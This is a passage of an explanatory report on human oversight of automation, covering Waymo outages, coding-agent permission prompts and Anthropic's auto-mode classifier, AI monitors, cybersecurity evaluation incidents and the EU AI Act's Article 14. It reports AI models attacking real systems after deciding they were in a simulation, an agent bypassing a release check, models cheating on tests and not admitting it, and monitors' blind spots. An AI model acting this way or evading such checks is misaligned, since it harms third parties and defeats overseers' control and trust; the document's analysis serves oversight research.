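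Both changes address only dark traffic signals, but the next surge may have another cause. On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks. Several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes despite advance planning, and tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of them, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to require companies to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, adapt their service during emergencies, share live data with cities and show through tests that their cars can handle large events.

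The city's agencies had already asked the utilities commission in February for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and exercises to test them. Waymo had told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that its current rulemaking needed to address. The city's request is reasonable even if Waymo's fixes work, because more cars will send more requests in the next emergency and the hotline had also failed before the blackout. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers called it five times without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

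California's Department of Motor Vehicles did restrict Waymo in November 2026, but for a different reason. It ordered the company to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the order to its cars' recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

Regulators still lack public figures on the capacity of Waymo's remote staff. The company at first claimed its count of stops was confidential, then released it voluntarily. SFCTA reports that at the March hearing Waymo declined to say how many remote workers it had for each car, how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would increase its capacity. Without the number of workers and the time they need for each request, the city cannot calculate how large a surge in requests they could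 handle.

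## AI agents and the people who approve their work

A Waymo car that cannot tell whether to cross a dark intersection stops and asks a remote worker. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a user, can ask far more often. In the most cautious setting, the agent shows a permission prompt before most actions, and the user approves or refuses each one. A person therefore reviews almost every risky step, but has to spot one bad command among dozens of harmless ones. In an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026, people approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands they saw. Anthropic has since replaced most prompts with an automated check by default.

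### How a coding agent works

An agent combines a language model, which produces text, with a program that turns some of that text into actions such as opening a file or running a command. Anthropic describes the work of its agent, Claude Code, as a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying the result. If a user asks it to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit the code and run the tests again. The result of each step goes back into the model and affects the next step. One request can lead to dozens of actions, and the agent can run any command the user could.

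Overseeing an AI agent is supervisory control in Sheridan and Hennessy's strict sense, because the agent measures the effects of its own actions and corrects them. The agent can also keep working after something it relies on has failed.

| What the agent relies on | How it can fail | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results | A web page is out of date or contains planted instructions | The results, in the session record |
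| Current files | Someone changes a file after the agent has read it | Perhaps nothing, since the note about the change goes to the agent |
| The user's instructions | An early rule drops out when the software summarizes a long session | How full the agent's memory is, on request |
| Passing tests | The tests do not cover the fault | That the tests passed |
| Correct permissions | An "always allow" rule covers more than the user meant | The permission mode, and any command that still needs approval |
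| The right environment | A database that looks like a test copy is the live one | Often only a name in a command |

The third row is easy to overlook. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so Claude Code replaces a long conversation with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early on. A user who told the agent at the start not to change the billing files could find hours later that it no longer has that rule. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session.

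Claude Code's status bar shows which permission mode is on, so the user does not have to remember it. The user has to check most of the other conditions the agent relies on. The permission prompt shows the proposed action but not the assumptions behind it, so a command to delete a database looks the same whether the database is a spare copy or the live one.

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an employee asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. To refuse that command, a person would have had to notice that the agent had guessed which job the user meant, and that the job might belong to someone else.

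### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is a decline in the attention users give to each prompt after approving many. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent instead presents a plan for the whole task, they reject it 39 percent of the time.

An approval rate of 97 percent could come from careful review. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Comparing this with how often users reject plans is also unreliable, because people can reject a plan when they prefer a different design, even if it poses no danger. Still, users probably do read plans more carefully than commands, because a plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and in ordinary language.

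Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it run any command. 62 percent of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Factory staff removed the safety doors from a bottle-trimming machine for much the same reason.

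### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding tasks with the agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then tested the same commands on auto mode, its automated check, in which a second AI model (a classifier) decides whether to block an action.

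The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often only the testers or only the classifier caught a command, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
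| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of catches from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16, based on their overall rate of 13.6 percent. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some commands were hard for both to recognize, which made the testers an even weaker backup than their overall rate implies.

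Testers also refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked through quickly.

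Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, since people who use auto mode get more work out of the agent. The testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Developers with their own code at risk would probably catch more of the dangerous commands. But even at three times the testers' rate, they would miss more than half, so the conclusion would not change.

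A more serious limitation is that the testers were not working on their own projects. Unlike a hired tester or a classifier, a project's owner knows what they meant by a request. The experiment therefore leaves out the cases where a user's judgment is likely to be most valuable.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

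### How the automated check works

Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, because reading changes nothing and the user can undo the edits. A classifier reviews commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. The second uses more reasoning to review whatever the first flagged.

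The company tested this design on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts false alarms by about 95 percent but more than doubles the misses. Designers face the same tradeoff when they raise an alarm's threshold. The miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to, a mistake that the user could correct. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history.

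False alarms matter less here than on a hospital ward because the agent handles them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to proceed. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is unwanted (an invented figure). The classifier would then block about 0.83 unwanted actions and 4 harmless ones in every 1,000, so only 17 percent of its blocks would be correct. By the rule for automatic stops in the Therac-25 section, blocking is still worthwhile if a missed action does more than about five times as much harm as a needless block, as deleting the wrong database easily would.

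Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This involves the user when the agent has repeatedly failed to find an acceptable way forward, and leaves them far fewer prompts to read.

Some actions come close to having a true interlock. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Users can also write their own "deny" rules, which according to Anthropic block an action in every mode, even when the prompts are off. If the server that runs the check returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks it. By contrast, when FirstEnergy's alarm program failed, operators received no alarms and assumed that nothing was wrong.

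Two outside companies have also tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in material it read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the Claude models running in auto mode. This result is weaker evidence for the check than it seems, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09 percent of the attacks without it.

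Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For routine commands, the case for an automated check is strong because it does not tire and catches far more than people who are clicking through prompts, although the check also relies on certain conditions being met.

### When the monitor falls behind

Anthropic and OpenAI also use AI models to monitor their internal coding agents. Much of this monitoring happens after the work is done. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), an article on an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the organization SaferAI, reports that OpenAI's monitor reviews about 99.9 percent of the company's internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. By then, someone may already have accepted the code. At Anthropic, people read roughly 30 summaries a week.

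According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01 percent of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. So small a share would be reasonable if the monitors passed on everything important to reviewers, but they still have gaps in coverage and sometimes fail. The paper therefore proposes that companies measure how reliably their human reviewers catch problems, accounting for those gaps and failures.

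A monitor can also become outdated without any sign of a fault. When a company switches to a new model, its agents behave differently at once, but the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old model until someone updates it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies an engineering method of hazard analysis to such problems. One of its requirements is that the system itself must detect when a model has outgrown its safeguards, and then either upgrade them or restrict the model to what they can handle.

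### Finished work that looks right

An agent can run only safe commands and still produce code that does the wrong thing. The user therefore has to judge the finished work, usually on the evidence that it passes its tests. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people make this judgment.

Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct solution, one faulty solution that failed the supplied checks, and one faulty solution that passed them. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

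They fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. After 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence was almost useless as a sign of whether they had found the fault.

Most participants tried to check the agent's work. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. The researchers traced how far each unsuccessful attempt to check got.

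| Where the attempt stopped | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

More than half of the failures were in the second row. These participants were active, but nothing they did could have exposed the fault. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks or messages would have rated them well. Participants who fixed a defect spent more of their time not typing, 62 percent against 43 percent, probably because they were reading and thinking. They also took nearly twice as long, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8.

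A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50 percent). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9 percent). One success may therefore be enough to restore unwarranted trust. But the second group had only six people, and overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the effect as suggestive.

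Feedback appeared to help more. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Their checks in the second round were better targeted but no more frequent. Practice may explain part of the improvement. The tasks were also small and artificial, and success rates ranged from 8 to 75 percent because some faults were much easier to find than others. For these reasons, the overall figure of 39 percent is a poor guide to how often developers miss defects at work.

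### The tests that were connected to the internet

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its safety tests had internet access, which it had assumed they lacked. The tests measured how well its models could break into computers. In each one, the model had to find a hidden piece of text on another machine in a simulated network, and Anthropic told it that it had no internet access. The network was open to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Models broke into the systems of real organizations.

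The evaluations relied on isolation, and nothing signaled when it failed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that neither company knew of the open connection until a review of 141,006 test runs that July. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic later found a fourth from January. At least two of the affected organizations had not noticed the intrusions either.

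Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the statement that there was no internet access reflected what people had intended, and nobody had measured the actual state. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs live, would have helped expose the problem sooner. A simple program could also have tried to reach an outside address before and during each run, and stopped the run if it got through. A mistaken stop would only have delayed a test, so this was a good place for an interlock.

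The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered a similar incident sooner. A mistake in one of its tests had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert that did not depend on the model or the test.

### An agent that explained the evidence away

The Royal Majesty's autopilot had no means of recognizing that its position was wrong. Anthropic's models, by contrast, came across plenty of evidence that they were on the real internet. The three that Anthropic first reported responded differently:

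- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and continued.
- An internal research model concluded at first that it was in a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realized that its target was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour.

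Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had acted on false information. It withdrew that reading in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the record, with edits that made it clearer that the environment was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same tool results one at a time and without the history, were much more likely to judge that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had acted recklessly and that its reasoning had been biased toward continuing the task.

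The failed isolation and the models' behavior both help explain the incidents. Anthropic believes, almost certainly correctly, that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. But a model that stopped and reported a working internet connection would have revealed the fault the first time it occurred. An agent can in principle detect faults in its own environment, but these models did so unreliably because the task gave them a reason to discount what they found.

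Anthropic then tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents. The auto mode classifier, which evaluates actions, would have blocked two of them. A newer monitor that reads the model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior by reading an agent's actions and reasoning are weakening.

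This supports an unusual choice in auto mode's design. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic hides the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. One drawback is that the classifier cannot tell whether a job number in a command came from a real search or the agent made it up. The classifier is also only partly independent of the agent, because it is normally a Claude model itself and may share some of the agent's weaknesses.

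### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Approval fatigue develops within hours. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents also harm their users more gradually, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users lose skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, and new users may never acquire it. Supervising an agent is also harder than watching a single process, because the user has to pursue their own goal, approve steps, check results and foresee side effects at the same time.

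The paper describes a danger that was absent from the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals from users, including whether they approve the output. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those would make later users less careful, and their approvals would reinforce the pattern. This loop could not form between a pilot and an autothrottle, because an autothrottle does not learn from the pilot's reactions.

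The short-term part of this case has good support, including the decline in Anthropic's longer sessions, but the long-term part is less certain. In Dissanayake's experiment, people who used agents often were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects than people who rarely did. However, the experiment's 36 participants were too few to rule out an effect, and those who used agents most may have started out as better programmers. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

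Some argue that people will learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan that is already under way. Another is that agents are improving faster than people can adjust to them. The second reply is weaker, because better agents may also make fewer mistakes that users need to catch.

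Their remedies mostly aim to use human attention sparingly:

- The agent finishes a logical unit of work, and the user reviews it as a whole.
- Software checks whatever does not require judgment.
- Before an important decision, users write down their own view and only then see the agent's recommendation.
- Employers schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do some of the work without AI.
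- Someone plants known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them.

Planted errors are especially practical for software. Every few weeks, a company could alter the text of a prompt that its developers see, as Anthropic did in its experiment. This would measure their attention on real projects and show them what they had missed. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

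### Where the comparison with machinery fails

The lessons from ships, aircraft and refineries apply to agents only in part, because an agent's dependencies change with each task. Engineers can list most of what a machine depends on. An autothrottle, for example, needs a correct height, so a designer can add a second altimeter and compare the readings. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, which makes it impossible to list all their sequences of actions and failures in advance, so nobody could have written an alarm for every wrong assumption an agent might make about a job, a folder or a password.

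Designers can still limit the consequences of a failure without knowing its cause. A rule that secrets may not leave the company's computers works whether the agent misread an instruction, trusted a planted message or mistook the real internet for a simulation. Similarly, Boeing's limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer protects a 737 MAX even if both angle-of-attack vanes are wrong. Such limits work best for harms that are easy to define and hard to undo, and they don't prevent mistakes such as code that leaves out refunds without producing an error.

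Unlike a stuck valve, an agent may also look for a way around a safeguard. In one of the cases that Anthropic designed auto mode to block, a check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. An interlock for an agent therefore has to cover other routes to the same result, and the agent should not be able to change the interlock's settings.

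When an AI agent submits code for review, it usually attaches an account of what it did and why. Help Net Security reports that this account tends to pull reviewers toward the agent's stated intention, even when they can judge the code themselves. The radio altimeter on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, by contrast, gave a false height with no explanation to support it.

Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is not a reliable check. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for the answer. When researchers asked afterward, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. The models may sometimes have misunderstood the rules, but a supervisor who relied on their answers would still be misled.

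A report can also be accurate but omit something important. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models written descriptions of medical scans that mentioned both a lung nodule and a life-threatening condition. The models almost always included the life-threatening condition when asked to report everything significant, but mentioned it in only 8 to 53 percent of cases when asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule. These models are no longer current, and a model tested elsewhere in the study largely avoided the problem, so the rates may not apply to newer agents. But a developer who asks an agent only whether the tests pass could similarly get a correct answer that doesn't mention a deleted file.

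In a small follow-up, Shin gave a second model the same cases with an open question, and it recovered every omitted finding. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a related safeguard, comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. The log has to come from the software that carries out the commands, because a log that the agent writes or can edit would be another report from the agent.

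## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

Companies that build coding agents largely decide for themselves how people supervise those agents. Human oversight will be a legal duty for AI systems that the European Union classes as high-risk, such as those that sort emergency patients or decide on welfare benefits. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to monitor, correct and stop these systems. But it does not explicitly require a system to alert its overseer when something the system relies on has failed.

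### What the Act requires

The Act divides the duty of human oversight between the provider, which puts a system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For a hospital system, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer is the hospital.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended to July 2026. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", it must enable overseers to:

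- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, including to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

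The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14 prescribes a specific check only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control.

The provider must also supply instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must state the expected accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. They must also cover the oversight measures, maintenance and, when appropriate, specifications for the input data.

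The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of a deployer, such as a hospital. The hospital must follow the system's instructions, use them to monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative". It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must report this and suspend use, but a silent failure gives it no such reason.

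### A triage model with old blood tests

Suppose an emergency department uses a model that ranks waiting patients by urgency, based on their vital signs and blood tests. At 2:00 a.m. the laboratory's data feed stops, and the model keeps using the last results it received. At 2:40 the laboratory finds that one patient's lactate has risen from 1.4 to 5.2 millimoles per liter, a sign that her organs may be short of oxygen. The model still uses the old figure and ranks her ninth, on a list that looks normal to the nurse.

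Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not mention alarms or stale data, so none of them expressly requires the system to alert the nurse when a data feed is lost. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, may oblige the provider to plan for a lost feed, but a system can be built to keep working through a failure without alerting anyone.

The best basis for such a duty is the requirement in Article 14 that overseers be able to detect malfunctions. If nothing on the screen distinguishes a working feed from a broken one, the nurse cannot detect this malfunction, and the system probably does not comply. But the provider could reply that it left the measure to the hospital, with instructions for nurses to compare the list with the laboratory's records every hour. That might meet the wording of Article 14, but it would be a poor safeguard. The Royal Majesty's officers also made hourly checks,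 and missed the letters "DR" every time. Even a nurse who never missed a check could work from a wrong list for almost an hour.

The Act therefore gives the nurse a good claim to be able to find out that a condition the automation relies on has failed, but a weaker claim to an alarm. The US rules on alerting systems in new airliners and on monitoring power-grid alarms are more specific.

Showing the time of each blood test would help, but an old time may only mean that nobody has ordered another test. To distinguish a broken feed from a lack of new results, the software needs a heartbeat signal from the laboratory every minute, even when there are no results to send. If the signal stopped, the software could sound an alarm, rank patients on vital signs alone, and clearly label the ranking as based only on those.

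An interlock that removed the list would be safe only if the nurses could still sort the patients in a full waiting room by hand. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, supports, "where appropriate", built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Recitals help to interpret the Act but do not create duties.

### Who would be at fault?

The answer depends on why the nurse did not know. No court has yet applied these duties, so the table gives only a plausible reading of the text.

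| What went wrong | Who probably breached the Act |
|---|---|
| The software could not detect a lost feed, and the instructions did not mention one | The provider |
| The instructions told the hospital to connect a feed alarm, and it did not | The hospital |
| The alarm worked, but the nurse had no training or no authority to set the ranking aside | The hospital |
| The hospital broke the feed while updating its laboratory software, and the model gave no sign | Possibly both |
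| A trained and well-supported nurse saw the alarm and ignored it | Perhaps neither |

The fourth case is the hardest. The hospital controlled the data, and although Article 26 does not say that data must be current, a blood test that the laboratory has superseded is hardly "relevant". But the provider should have planned for a lost feed, which is a foreseeable failure. The logs might settle the question if they recorded the age of the data behind each ranking.

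Articles 14 and 26 place no duty on the nurse personally, though employment law or professional rules may. Whether the patient receives compensation depends on liability law, and a breach of the Act does not by itself decide it.

### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2, 2026. Its stated reason is the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities.

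| Type of high-risk system | Example | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Deciding who receives unemployment benefits | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | Software that diagnoses disease from scans | August 2, 2028 |

The triage model could fall into either group. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, emergency-department systems come under Annex III if they prioritize patients without performing a clinical assessment. But Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* that, under draft guidelines, triage systems may also qualify as medical devices. A device that needs approval from an outside assessor comes under Annex I. A model that estimates urgency from blood tests is probably a device of this kind, so the later date would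 apply.

Many hospitals could use such a model for years after that without these duties applying. The Act will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the amending regulation's preamble, this exemption extends to new copies of the same model, so a company that sold its first copy in July 2028 could keep selling an unchanged version to other hospitals. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design has not changed.

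The amendments also let the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2, 2027. This power does not cover the hospital's duties under Article 26. Cars and machinery mostly fall under their own sector laws, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Article 14 would therefore not apply directly to most of the vehicles and machines in the earlier sections.

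A separate duty to teach staff about AI is now weaker. Organizations must support staff in learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must still have the necessary competence and training.

### The missing standard

Article 14 leaves the details to technical standards. The European Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on subjects including human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. Once the Commission has formally accepted a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

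CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first published standard supporting the Act, a standard for how providers manage quality. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives October 14, 2026, as the date it gained formal status. A provider could follow the standard and still have no agreed test of whether a nurse can detect a lost feed.

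The human oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft that fall. Public comment was due to end on October 7, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page by the German standards body DIN. The draft is mainly for providers and does not focus on any one sector, so it is unlikely to specify how old a blood test may be.

To speed up the delayed AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that they could skip the final vote on a draft approved at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says they would then leave comments on the draft until the next version. If the human oversight draft takes this route, a hospital that spotted a gap in it would have to wait for a revision for the gap to be fixed.

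### Can people do what the Act asks?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that people cannot do what human oversight policies expect of them, and that these policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. He would require institutions to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports Green, including the finding that testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands they saw. The clause on automation bias seems especially weak, because a nurse can know that people trust computers too much and still have no reason to doubt a particular ranking. Gaube and colleagues share part of Green's concern, warning that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it.

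One reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions, and that the law should secure them. Sterz and colleagues list four such conditions, which Faas and colleagues adopt. The Act covers some of them better than others.

| Condition | What the Act provides | The nurse in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: the means to intervene | Override, a way to stop the system, authority | Can move a patient up the list |
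| Epistemic access: knowledge of the risk | Monitoring, interpretation, instructions | Does not know that the feed has stopped |
| Self-control | Only "necessary support" | May be exhausted at the end of a night shift |
| Fitting intentions: motivation | Nothing specific | Wants to help, but may be under pressure to clear the queue |

All four conditions are necessary, so the power to override the list is useless here unless the nurse knows the list is wrong. The conditions are an answer to Green's argument only for organizations that can meet them, and for the rest they support his conclusion that human oversight is the wrong safeguard.

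Gaube and colleagues turn the duty into questions a designer can answer. For monitoring, they ask whether the right information is available, whether overseers detect it and whether they interpret it correctly. In the triage example, a heartbeat signal makes the information available, an alarm helps the nurse detect it, and training helps her understand that the rankings may be wrong. For intervention, they ask whether the overseer can act and whether the action is feasible at that moment.

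They also spread oversight over several layers. The nurse corrects individual rankings, technical staff watch for faults across many cases, and compliance officers enforce the rules. A lost feed should therefore alert the technical staff as well as the nurse, since she cannot repair it. Their template for documenting oversight includes a question about how the oversight tools might fail, with delayed data as an example.

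The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These cases show that the template helps people find weaknesses on paper, but the researchers did not measure whether it prevents harm. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting AI agents.

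Faas and colleagues studied how overseers experience their work. In four workshops, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The researchers used the workshops and research on job design to derive 12 considerations for designing oversight screens.

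A nurse who concentrates on borderline cases would save time but might not notice that the data feed is out of date. The patient in ninth place could look like a clear case because the old blood test was normal. Selective checking works only if something else confirms that the data are current.

Regulators will also need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that standards to guide such testing were still under development. A direct test would cut the laboratory feed in a simulation and count the nurses who notice in time. If the true miss rate were 10 percent, the chance that all of *n* nurses would notice would be 0.9^*n*, which falls below 5 percent at *n* = 29. A provider would therefore need all 29 of 29 nurses to notice to show with reasonable confidence that fewer than one nurse in 10 would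 miss the failure. Like other detection rates from simulators, this one would probably be higher than the rate in real use.
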